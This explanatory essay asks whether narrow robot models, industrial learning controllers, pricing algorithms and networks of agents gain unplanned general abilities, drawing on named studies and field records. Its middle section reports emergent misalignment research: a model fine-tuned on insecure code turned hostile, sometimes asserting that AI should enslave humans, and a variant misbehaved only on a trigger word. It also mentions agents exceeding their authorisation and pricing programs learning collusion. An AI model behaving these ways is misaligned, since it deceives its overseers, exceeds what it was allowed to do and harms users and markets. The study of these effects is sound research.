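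Most developers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from internet images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. They turn this "backbone" into a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot, in three steps:

1. They add an action output. In the usual design, which *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* describes, the backbone converts camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions into an internal summary. A smaller network, the action head, converts the summary into a short sequence of movements.
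2. They train the model to imitate demonstrations of many jobs by many kinds of robot, mostly recorded while people steered the robots remotely. Some developers mix in questions about pictures and other web data.
3. They fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, here demonstrations of one job such as picking tomatoes.

RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and wrote a step's number where a word would normally go, instead of using a separate action head. If a gripper could move up to 10 cm either way, each step would be about 0.8 mm. By contrast, in *Helix*, an earlier model from the American humanoid robot maker Figure, a slow vision-language part passes a summary to a fast controller that updates the robot's movements 200 times a second.

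### What carries over to new situations

RT-2 gave early evidence that a robot could use knowledge from web data that was not in its robot data. Its developers ran about 6,000 trials, and in unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1, an earlier model without a vision-language backbone. RT-2 could place an object on a particular icon, or choose a rock when asked for an improvised hammer, although no demonstration had covered these requests. But the web data gave it no new movements, so it could only apply the ones in its robot data to new purposes.

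Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether a robot model could learn from videos of people. They recorded three to five hours of people doing each of four jobs, tracked the people's hands, and treated the recordings as if they came from another type of robot. They then fine-tuned a model on equal amounts of this human data and robot data from the most similar job. They fine-tuned a baseline model on the robot data alone.

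| Job | What only the human videos showed | Robot data only | With human videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a spice rack | The kitchen used in the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom used in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give the share of attempts that succeeded, and the others give the share of objects the robot placed correctly. Each experiment had only 20 to 40 trials. With 20 trials, the dresser result would be ten successes against five, a gap that could fairly easily be due to chance.

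The human videos helped only when the model had already trained on a wide variety of robot jobs and places. Models with no robot training, or with a quarter of the full variety, gained nothing from them. Without the videos, even the most broadly trained model put brown and white eggs into the cartons more or less at random. Broad training had given it a latent ability to learn sorting from people, without teaching it to sort. A grower who tested such a robot on delivery would see it fail, and might not suspect that a few hours of video could teach it the job.

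Figure ran a larger test of Helix 2.5, which it announced in September 2026. It first trained the model on Index, its collection of videos of people's everyday activities, and then fine-tuned it separately to tidy up toys, fold towels and make beds. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026), Figure tested the model in 30 homes where the company had collected no data, with toys, towels and bedding absent from the fine-tuning data. A trial counted as a failure if the robot left any part of the job undone or a person had to step in for safety.

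Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that a robot running Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A model with the same design and fine-tuning data but no training on Index completed about 9%. Helix 2.5 started from random parameters instead of a vision-language backbone, so the improvement must have come from the videos of people in Index.

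That is a large difference, but it shows only that three jobs carried over to new homes, a much weaker result than carrying over to new jobs. Figure could have tested for latent ability by having the version that had learned to make beds try to fold a towel.

All these results come from the companies that built the models, though RT-2 went through peer review. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that independent reviewers had not yet checked the Helix 2.5 figures. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports Figure's caution that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

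### How much of the backbone's knowledge survives

Training a vision-language model to control a robot can wreck its ability to answer questions. Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TwinBrainVLA* with POPE, a set of questions about whether particular objects appear in a picture. One model's score fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training only on robot data. Mixing in an equal amount of general picture questions didn't prevent a steep decline.

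The near-zero score probably exaggerates the loss. The questions are yes-or-no, so a model that guessed would get about half of them right. A score of 0.04% suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, which is different from losing the ability to recognise objects such as chairs.

Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this distinction in *Bring Back Language to Actions*. The original vision-language model scored 53.8% on a standard set of questions about photographs, while two robot models built from it scored 9.9% and 8.2%. But when they asked the second robot model to describe a scene, its broken text still contained relevant words such as "Kitchen pan" and "Robot". The model could still recognize some of what was in the scene but had lost much of its ability to form sentences about it.

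They then restored most of the lost performance by combining the two sets of parameters:

merged = original + α₁ · Δ₁ + α₂ · Δ₂ + …

The Δ terms are components of the change that robot training made to the original parameters. Each α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of a component to keep. Suppose a parameter started at 0.50, and robot training added 0.30 through one component and subtracted 0.10 through another, giving 0.70. If the first component matters for movement and the second mainly damages language, the program might keep all of the first and a fifth of the second, giving 0.50 + 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.78.

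The merged model got 48.7% on the photograph questions. On three sets of simulated robot tasks, it succeeded 88% to 93% of the time, compared with 88% to 96% for the robot model. Simply averaging the parameters worked far worse and mostly destroyed the model's ability to control the robot.

This shows that the loss of knowledge need not be permanent. It doesn't prove that the robot model still held the knowledge, because the merger puts part of the original model back. Anyone with both models' files could restore much of the knowledge by adjusting the α values, without retraining, and a supplier could send out the result as a software update.

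Other methods avoid most of the damage. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes rewriting robot demonstrations as text, so that the new training data resemble the data the backbone was originally trained on. The resulting model kept over 85% of the backbone's performance on questions about pictures, and its developers tested it in more than 800 trials on real robots. Yu and colleagues used two copies of the backbone, one frozen and one that learned to control the robot and could draw on the frozen copy. With one backbone, this raised the average success rate in simulation from 52.5% to 58.4%. A picking robot with this design would contain a complete, undamaged vision-language model, and its maker would have a commercial reason to keep it.

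### Testing a robot that only picks tomatoes

Asking the robot questions in text is an obvious test, but only good answers would be informative, because fine-tuning may have damaged the robot's language output more than its knowledge. Some robots also have no text output.

A better test would use movements the robot has already learned. The tester could lay four picture cards on a table and ask the robot to put a tomato on the animal that lays eggs. The demonstrations covered picking up and placing tomatoes, so only the knowledge needed to choose the card would be new. In 40 trials, a robot that guessed would get about 10 right, and its chance of getting 20 or more right would be less than 1 in 1,000. The tester should also check that the robot can follow an easy instruction, such as putting the tomato on the nearest card, because a robot that received the same instruction throughout fine-tuning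 may have learned to ignore instructions.

If the robot fails, a retraining test could still find hidden knowledge. A researcher would train a copy to answer a few hundred questions about subjects such as animals and furniture, then ask it about tools and weather. Correct answers on the new subjects would have to come from knowledge the copy already had. For comparison, the researcher would do the same with a network of the same size trained from scratch on tomato picking alone.

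Passing the tests would show that the robot had kept broad knowledge. To show general ability, it would also have to do different kinds of jobs, such as finding a fault in a pump. Since the robot's parameters are frozen, the grower would need to repeat the tests only when the supplier sends a new version or someone gives the robot new tools or memory.

### When narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

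Fine-tuning can also change how a general model behaves outside its job. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect the team first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, sometimes asserting that AI should enslave humans.

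On a selected set of such questions, it gave misaligned answers (contrary to its developers' intentions) about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model, and close to zero for weaker models.

In control experiments, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the intention the examples imply. They also trained a model that misbehaved only when the request contained a certain word, so a test without that word would miss the problem.

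Later experiments suggest the effect is real but uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that its strength varied between questions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that much of this variation is predictable, because questions closer to the training data in the original model's internal representation draw worse answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data and consider the evidence less robust than earlier work had claimed.

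Tests of the same effect in robot controllers are hard to find. The nearest experiment is in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, where Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model on 1,500 examples of racist remarks about photographs of faces. Another AI model then scored its answers to unrelated questions on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. The fine-tuned model averaged 71 on questions with pictures and 41 on text-only questions, while the original model averaged about 1 on questions with pictures. These averages use the worst of three answers to each question, so they are higher than a typical answer would score.

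Developers build robots from models like this one, but Gulati and Raval measured only what it wrote. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) points out that a robot's stated plan and its movements can disagree, so a test would need to score both. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of the picking robot on careful demonstrations and another on careless ones, in which the operator drops fruit and ignores the warning light. If the second copy also became careless when handing someone a knife, the effect would extend to the robot's movements.

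This is weak evidence of new ability, since GPT-4o could already write hostile sentences before anyone fine-tuned it. But it shows that training a general model for a narrow job can also change its behavior outside that job, and a grower who checked only the tomatoes couldn't notice those changes.

### Language-model agents in plant software

Manufacturers can also bring general models into a plant through its office software. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and uses other software to carry it out. The German engineering company Siemens showed several products based on AI agents at an automation trade fair in Nuremberg in November 2026. Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production* describes the approach as goal-based automation, in which the manufacturer specifies a result and the AI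 works out how to achieve it.

One product, the Autonomous Production Planner, has several agents that draw up production schedules together. Siemens expects it to cut manual planning by 70% and costs by up to 20%, according to a Russian report, *Siemens создаёт ИИ-робота, который самостоятельно распаковывает поставки электронных компонентов* (2026). The software tests each schedule on a digital twin, a simulation of the factory, before releasing it, as Daws (2026) also notes in *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels*. Siemens has been testing agents for this job at its electronics factory in Erlangen, where a person makes the final decision in dialogue with them, according to cash.ch's *Siemens und Nvidia wollen Fabriken automatisieren*.

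The digital twin can catch a schedule that would leave a machine without parts, but it isn't designed to find out what else the agents can do. If they run on general language models, as the dialogue suggests, they could probably also draft a contract or write a program, and the main limit on them is which software they can access. That access is growing. Automation World's *Siemens Integrates Agentic AI Into Additive Manufacturing To Enable Adaptive Production* describes another agent, which designs robot grippers. A user describes an object and a task, and the agent directly uses functions of the engineering software to choose a type of gripper, change its shape, simulate it and prepare the files for 3D printing.

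Siemens has also given general-purpose robots narrow jobs at its Erlangen factory. It is developing a robot there that opens cartons and takes out reels of components, which vary too much for a fixed program. People taught it by remote control. In an earlier trial, a wheeled humanoid moved containers. Siemens (2026) reported 60 moves an hour, more than eight hours of operation and a success rate above 90%, which would still allow up to 47 failures in 480 attempts. These are company figures, and they measure only the assigned job, so they don't show whether the robot has broad latent abilities.

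Several AI companies reported in 2026 that general agents given narrow tasks had done things they weren't authorised to do. A factory therefore can't rely on the job description alone to limit what an agent does. It also needs to restrict the agent's access to other software.

### Was the generality designed in?

A sceptic could object that none of this is unplanned intelligence, because Google DeepMind, Figure and Physical Intelligence set out to build general models. A grower who buys one and discovers that it can stack crates has only learned that a general machine was doing a narrow job.

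The objection is right about most of the evidence here, because a developer who collects data on thousands of jobs surely foresees crate stacking. The picking robot would then be a case of poor communication between supplier and customer. It would not support the idea that ordinary automation can become intelligent by itself, because the heating loop and the grading camera have no general training to draw on.

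But developers can plan for broad abilities without foreseeing each one. Kareer and colleagues suspected that varied robot training would let a model learn from videos of people, but had to run the experiment to find out. Betley and colleagues did not expect training on insecure code to make a model hostile. Developers also build on each other's models. One company trains the backbone, another turns it into a robot model, and a third fine-tunes it for work with tomatoes. The first may never have considered greenhouse work, which may be all the third has tested. An ability could then surprise all three, though it would still depend on the first company's choice to train broadly.

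The objection also matters less to the grower than to someone asking where intelligence comes from. A robot that can open the chemical store is equally dangerous whether or not an engineer foresaw that it could. Before installation, the grower could ask the supplier which backbone the robot uses, which parts of the backbone stayed frozen, and which tests outside its job the robot has passed or failed.

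## Records from learning controllers in plants, greenhouses and fields

A few learning controllers have run for months or years at real sites, and their owners have published some of what happened. Unlike laboratory experiments, these records don't include saved copies of the controllers or repeated runs, and most come from companies that built, sold or bought the systems. But they show what the controllers were given, what they learned and what limited them.

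### A distillation column, two cooling plants and a warehouse fleet

At a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a distillation column separates butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control-system maker Yokogawa. Neither PID control nor more advanced model-based control had fully solved the problem.

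In January 2022, a controller trained by reinforcement learning took over two valves at a plant for 35 days. Yokogawa (2022) reported that all the product met the required standard. The plant formally adopted the controller the next year, when Yokogawa (2023) said it used 40% less steam than manual control.

The controller learned on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then examined its choices and trained it further if its behaviour was hard to explain or had no clear energy benefit. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted. It now makes routine valve adjustments itself, within rule-based limits, while people watch and can switch it off. In 2026, a manager at the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, said it had run for more than four years without model-related problems. He was speaking at Yokogawa's own conference, so this is a customer's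 account rather than an independent audit.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a more closely measured trial. A controller called BCOOLER ran the water-chilling equipment at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, it alternated days with the existing rule-based controller for three months. The researchers excluded the two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. The equipment used about 9% less energy under BCOOLER on the campus and 13% less in the other building.

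Every five minutes, BCOOLER generated about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings and predicted each one's results. It discarded those likely to push a sensor reading past its limit, then usually chose the remaining option with the lowest predicted energy use. People had written 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on the readings. A hand-written rule decided how many chillers to run. The old controller took over if BCOOLER found no permitted option or if either company was uncomfortable with its choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still counts this work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

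Amazon's system handles far more machines. *DeepFleet* (2025) describes four neural networks that predict how robots will move around a warehouse floor. The most accurate overall had learned from about 5 million robot-hours of records. When it predicted a minute of movement on unfamiliar data, its predicted positions were on average 8.7 metres from the real ones, after an adjustment for timing. Its estimate of the share of time lost to congestion was off by only 3.4%.

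That test used recorded data, not live control. When Amazon announced its millionth robot, it said the technology would make fleet travel 10% more efficient. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) reports the company's claim that travel time has fallen by 10%. This figure matches the forecast, and without a published before-and-after comparison it's hard to know whether anyone measured it separately.

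DeepFleet's developers call it a foundation model because they hope to adapt it to several jobs, including forecasting congestion and choosing routes. But it learned only from the movements of warehouse robots, while the model in the greenhouse's picking robot also learned from web images and text. DeepFleet is therefore much less likely than that model to have latent abilities unrelated to its job.

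### Greenhouses, fields and milking sheds

The closest real equivalents of the greenhouse's climate optimiser come from the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, a contest that Wageningen University & Research has run in the Netherlands since 2018. In the first edition, five teams each grew cucumbers remotely for four months in a 96-square-metre compartment. Their algorithms chose the set points, and an ordinary process computer operated the heaters, vents and lamps. Workers pruned the plants on the teams' instructions.

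In the first Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, in 2018, the winning algorithm outperformed experienced growers. In the second, which used cherry tomatoes, every AI team outperformed the growers, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Artificial intelligence beats grower in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge 2019/2020*. The fourth, in 2024, used dwarf tomatoes, and the algorithms had full control of the greenhouse from early September, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced*. HortiDaily's *WUR announces winners of Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* reports that the reference growers harvested the equivalent of just under 35 kg per square metre per year and came fourth of six participants. These growers had used advice from a project on autonomous cultivation, so they were no longer a purely human baseline. Wageningen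 University & Research's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* announces a fifth edition for 2026.

Each team had one compartment and one crop, so luck may account for some of the differences in profit. The algorithms also had weaknesses in their own task, such as deciding when to harvest, which all the teams in 2024 found hard.

Camera-guided sprayers and milking robots are ordinary commercial products with even narrower jobs. A sprayer's vision model detects weeds and opens only the nozzles above them, so it saves more herbicide when there are fewer weeds. The farmer still chooses the chemical and when to spray. A milking robot identifies each cow by her tag, checks whether she is due for milking, finds her teats with a camera or laser and attaches the cups. People deal with sick animals and cows that won't come in. Some cows learn that the stall dispenses feed and come back early, so the robot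 has to turn them away.

| System | What it receives | What it can change | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi controller | Sensor readings from the plant | Two valves | Apparently none; engineers install new versions |
| BCOOLER | 50 measurements every five minutes | 12 settings, such as a chiller's water temperature, between 40 and 52 °F (4 to 11 °C) | Retrained every day |
| DeepFleet | Robots' positions, headings, destinations and loads, and the floor layout | Predictions of robot movements, which Amazon says it uses to coordinate traffic | Trained on past records |
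| Wageningen algorithms | Climate and crop sensors, sometimes cameras | Set points for climate, light, water and nutrients | Depends on the team's method |
| Camera-guided sprayer | Pictures of the ground | Which nozzles open | Usually none |
| Milking robot | Cow's tag, teat positions, milk measurements | Gate, feed, arm and cups | Usually only stored records for each cow |

### What changed during service

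Yokogawa's accounts disagree about whether the Yokkaichi controller changed. Its 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after the plant shut down for maintenance. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a new, more stable version started work in April 2022, after the shutdown. Engineers had modified it using records of how the first version behaved. Anyone investigating a surprise there would need the files to settle which account is right. Both accounts are compatible with a model that didn't change while it ran the plant, since they describe learning on a simulator and changes by engineers.

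BCOOLER kept learning, but a day's operation gave it only about 300 new examples. There was roughly ten times as much data from the old rule-based controller, but that controller's choices were so repetitive that networks trained on its records often ignored the settings and predicted energy use from the other measurements alone.

Luo and colleagues responded by choosing the networks' inputs more carefully and eventually training only on BCOOLER's own data. Those data were more varied, partly because BCOOLER tried a promising but uncertain option in 5% of its decisions. The trial was too short to measure how much each change helped.

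BCOOLER's savings grew during the trial. More data may have improved its predictions, but the researchers had also fixed software faults, and autumn weather may have left more room for savings. An earlier Google system improved more. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that its savings rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months, and they attribute the rise to the growing amount of training data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count that system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been a form of predictive control. Either way, the improvement was in cooling efficiency and doesn't show that the system had learned to do anything else.

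### Unexpected solutions to the set task

Several of these systems surprised the people who worked with them. During the 35-day trial at Yokkaichi, operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they "had not thought of". The controller could move both valves at once, which a person could not do. The staff later said they could learn new techniques by watching it.

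At Google's data centres, the system used winter weather to make colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. In a similar trade-off, BCOOLER often ran the cooling towers harder than the old controller did, and the colder water saved more energy in the chillers than the towers used.

BCOOLER also compensated for badly calibrated sensors. In one case, water in the main supply pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F, and warmer water was cheaper to produce. A sensor inside one chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the main pipe, so with the chiller set to 45 °F, the main sensor would read only 43 °F. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F so that the main sensor read exactly 45 °F.

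BCOOLER probably chose the 47 °F set point because its networks had learned to predict the main sensor's reading from the settings, and the 2 °F difference was part of the pattern in their data. An engineer who saw the set point might think that the controller had broken a rule or diagnosed a faulty sensor, but the networks had no way to report which sensor was wrong. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor overnight, the same set point could make the water too warm until the networks had learned from enough new data.

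All of the cases above are unexpected solutions, in which a system uses its existing outputs to do better at its existing goal. BCOOLER, for example, could choose a combination of settings only after generating it as a permitted option, however odd the combination looked to an operator. None of these accounts describes anything close to an ability outside the system's task, such as diagnosing a pump or planning deliveries.

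Growers usually move dwarf tomato plants apart as they get bigger, but the 2024 greenhouse contest had a surprising result, which suggested that this wasn't necessary for a good yield. People spent the summer designing the algorithms, so the idea of close planting may have come from them rather than from the algorithms.

### What an absence of reports is worth

If thousands of learning controllers have worked for years and nobody has reported one with general ability, that is some evidence against such ability arising unplanned. The strength of that evidence depends on how many of the cases are independent and how likely it is that someone would have noticed general ability if it had appeared.

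Suppose that each of *n* independently trained controllers has a probability *p* of developing general ability. The probability that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which seeing no cases would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

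Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 100 controllers and no cases, it gives a bound of 3%, close to the exact 2.95%.

The rule assumes that someone would notice every case. If a case has only a probability *d* of leading to a public report, each controller has a probability p × d of producing one, and the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

Suppose 2,000 greenhouses each have a climate optimiser that trained separately, and after a year nobody has reported general ability in any of them. If every case would have been reported, the bound would be 3/2,000, or 0.15%. But there might be only a 10% chance that the ability would affect anything visible, a 50% chance that the grower would then recognise it, and a 20% chance that the grower would tell anyone outside the business. The chance of a report, *d*, would then be 1%, and the bound would rise to 15%.

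If *d* were 0.1%, the formula would give 150%, so the lack of reports would set no useful limit. Even if all 2,000 optimisers had general ability, there would be a 13.5% chance of receiving no reports.

The optimisers' limited data and narrow rewards are good reasons to expect the share that are general to be very close to zero. The 15% figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of that share, and it shows only that the lack of reports adds little to those reasons.

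### Why copies are not independent trials

Most machines of the same type run copies of the same software, and exact copies of a frozen model all have the same latent abilities. Suppose the 2,000 greenhouses use four frozen models, with 500 copies of each. Then *n* is 4 when estimating how often suppliers produce a model with latent general ability. If none of the four shows that ability, the exact 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%, even with perfect detection.

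Copies can still help with detection. If each of 500 growers independently has a 1% chance of discovering and reporting the ability, the chance that at least one will do so is over 99%. But growers who all use the model for the same job, with the same few outputs, will tend to miss the same things. If the ability can't affect a set point, running the model in 500 greenhouses is no more likely to reveal it than running it in one.

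Online learners fall somewhere in between, because they may start as copies and then learn from different data. Survey statisticians use an approximation for groups of similar cases, which gives a rough idea of how many independent trials they are worth:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the number of copies in each group, and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 2,000 optimisers in groups of 500 and ρ = 0.1, the effective number is 39. If ρ = 1, it is 4, as with the frozen models.

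Long service by one controller doesn't provide many independent trials either. At one decision every 15 minutes, a controller would make about 140,000 decisions in four years at Yokkaichi. The rule of three would then give a bound of about 1 in 47,000, but those decisions came from one controller, or successive versions of it, doing one job in one plant. They are much better evidence of its reliability with two valves than of any wider ability.

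### Why operators seldom look

Operators test whether a controller can do its job, because that is what they are paying for. At Yokkaichi, engineers checked whether the controller was stable, whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions and whether the product met its specification. Luo and colleagues tested whether their networks had learned a few dozen known relationships, such as how energy use changes when a chiller's set point rises by half a degree. Testing BCOOLER for unrelated skills would have taken specialists' time without any prospect of saving energy.

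Safety limits can also remove evidence. BCOOLER never considered combinations that broke the constraints on its settings, so its choices don't show what it would have done without them. At Yokkaichi, retraining models whose behaviour was hard to explain probably made surprises in service less common. These precautions are sensible, but they make an uneventful record less informative about what the system could do elsewhere.

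Testing a few controllers would provide better evidence than an absence of reports from many untested ones. Suppose researchers gave 60 controllers, trained separately at different sites, a test of unrelated skills that detects general ability 80% of the time. If none passed, the upper bound on the share with general ability would be 3/(60 × 0.8), or about 6%, compared with 15% for the 2,000 untested greenhouses.

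## Studies of many narrow systems acting together

Testing 60 controllers one at a time would miss an ability that exists only when they are connected. Engineers have studied effects like this for decades, mostly because they cause failures.

### Harm from controllers that all work properly

*Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems* (Hermann Kopetz, Andrea Bondavalli and colleagues, 2016) calls a property of a connected system emergent if it differs in kind from anything the parts do on their own. The paper sorts emergent effects by whether anyone expected them and whether they help or harm. It also points out that machines can influence each other without exchanging messages, when one changes something in the physical world that another measures.

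Suppose the greenhouse has a second loop that opens the roof vents when the air is too warm. The heating loop is set to 20 °C and the vent loop to 21 °C, so they should never run at the same time. But the heating loop's thermometer reads 0.8 °C too low, and the vent loop's reads 0.8 °C too high. The heating loop therefore heats the air to an actual temperature of 20.8 °C, while the vent loop cools it to 20.2 °C.

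If the heaters and vents are equally powerful, the air settles at 20.5 °C, and each loop has an error of 0.3 °C. With an integral gain of 0.5, each output rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 percentage points a minute, or 72 points over an eight-hour night. Heating that started at 20% ends at 92%, with the vents 72% open. Each program has run as its engineer wrote it, and the temperature looks fine, so the grower may not notice the problem until the gas bill arrives.

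A much larger case involved rooftop solar panels in Germany. Grid rules required their inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid, to disconnect as soon as the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz, just above its normal 50. This was harmless while there were few panels. By about 2011, there were so many that a brief rise in frequency on a sunny day could have switched off several times the 3 gigawatts that Europe's grid keeps in reserve for sudden losses. Engineers noticed the problem before it caused a blackout, and the government ordered changes to hundreds of thousands of installations.

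Nobody had specified either effect, but neither group of machines gained a skill. Pricing software is a better candidate.

### Pricing programs that learned not to compete

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing firms whose prices were set by reinforcement learning. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, so its whole knowledge was a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 numbers. Each number, *Q*, estimated the total profit that would follow from choosing a given price in a given situation. After every round, the program updated one of them:

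new Q = 0.85 × old Q + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best Q in the next situation)

If the old estimate is 6.0, the round's profit is 0.32 and the best next estimate is 6.4, the new estimate is 0.85 × 6.0 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.4) = 6.06. The factor of 0.95 makes profit one round later count slightly less. The programs chose prices mostly at random at first, then relied increasingly on their tables.

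In this market, each firm earns about 0.22 a round if both compete fully, and about 0.34 if they price like a single monopolist. The programs ended up earning about 0.32 each, roughly 85% of the possible gain over full competition. They could communicate only through their prices, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in response, and both prices returned to their earlier levels over the next several rounds. This punishment keeps high prices stable. If both firms are charging the monopoly price, a firm that undercuts the other can raise its profit by about 0.07 for one round, from 0.34 to 0.41. If the next round is fully competitive, it loses about 0.11, which is more than the extra profit it made. The programs' share of the possible gain fell to 64% with three firms and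 56% with four.

Critics doubt that this would happen in a real market. Learning took roughly 850,000 rounds, which would be 97 years for a firm that changed its price hourly. A firm could train its program in simulation first, but Nicolas Eschenbaum and colleagues found in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) that cooperation consistently broke down when trained programs faced rivals they had not trained against. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argue that some of the high prices arise because programs explore too little and settle on a high price before they learn that undercutting would be more profitable.

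In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied real petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred this from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to competitors. After apparent adoption, profit margins rose at stations with local competitors but not at those without. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had apparently adopted the software. In a 2020 version of the study, that rise was 28% and began about a year after adoption, as one might expect if the programs needed time to learn.

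There was no rise at stations without competitors, so it is unlikely that the software simply set better prices. But the researchers could not see the programs, so they could not tell whether the software was learning at all. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay have shown that fast, fixed rules for reacting to a competitor's price can also raise prices, without any learned punishment.

If the programs did learn to keep prices high, this is the best-documented case of a joint strategy that nobody programmed. It fits the third claim in one respect, because neither program could keep prices high alone. But each program's table would fit in about 14 kilobytes, and the program could only set a price. The programs also failed with unfamiliar rivals, which suggests that their skill didn't transfer even to the same job with a different partner.

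### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider whether a group could go far beyond one task. They work at Google DeepMind, and by artificial general intelligence (AGI) they mean a system that can do any task people routinely do. They suggest that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork", a network of specialised agents that is general although none of its members is. Their account, which builds on Eric Drexler's earlier idea of AI as a collection of services, has several steps:

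1. **Agents delegate.** One agent receives a request for a financial report. It asks a second to search for company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them with code, then combines the results.
2. **They share protocols.** Standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other, let agents find and use each other's skills.
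3. **Connecting them gets cheaper.** Businesses prefer a cheap specialist to an expensive general model when the specialist is good enough. If adding one to the network costs almost nothing, the network grows quickly.
4. **The network becomes general.** This could happen gradually as skills accumulate, or suddenly when someone introduces better software for dividing up the work. It might also happen without a central coordinator, if agents borrow or buy skills from each other.

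People could be part of such a network. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as manual work.

In *The gathering swarm*, a 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Gharbawi says he thinks general intelligence might arise from agents that each specialise in narrow tasks, much as ant colonies solve problems that no single ant can. His present-day examples include traffic signals and logistics networks, and he concedes that such systems clearly lack the agency that general intelligence requires. Each also does only one kind of job. The ant analogy has the same weakness, because a colony is good at finding food and building nests but cannot take up unrelated work.

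### A factory with four agents

A gearbox factory might use four software agents, one each for scheduling production, buying parts, planning maintenance and moving goods. If a bearing in a milling machine starts to vibrate, the maintenance agent requests a four-hour stop from the scheduler, a new bearing from the buyer and delivery to the machine from the mover. The factory loses little production, a result none of the four agents could have arranged alone.

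So delegation could plausibly work, but this result is planned, because the company bought the agents to cooperate in this way. It would be different if the scheduler and the buyer began to fill idle hours with work for other companies, which would be a new kind of job that nobody had asked for.

Shared protocols would make the agents much easier to connect. If a plant has 40 systems and each pair needs a custom link, engineers have to build 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 links. With a common protocol, they need only 40 adapters. But a protocol carries messages without adding any ability to act on them. The PLC on the milling machine can report a temperature or accept a command to stop, but it couldn't interpret a request from the maintenance agent to work out why the bearing failed.

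Integration is getting easier faster in offices than on factory floors. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), a management researcher admits he was wrong to expect that groups of agents would need careful design, like a company, because they have learned to organise their own work. This doesn't remove the extra work in a factory, where some PLCs may be decades old and an engineer has to check that a new connection can't start a machine while someone is reaching into it.

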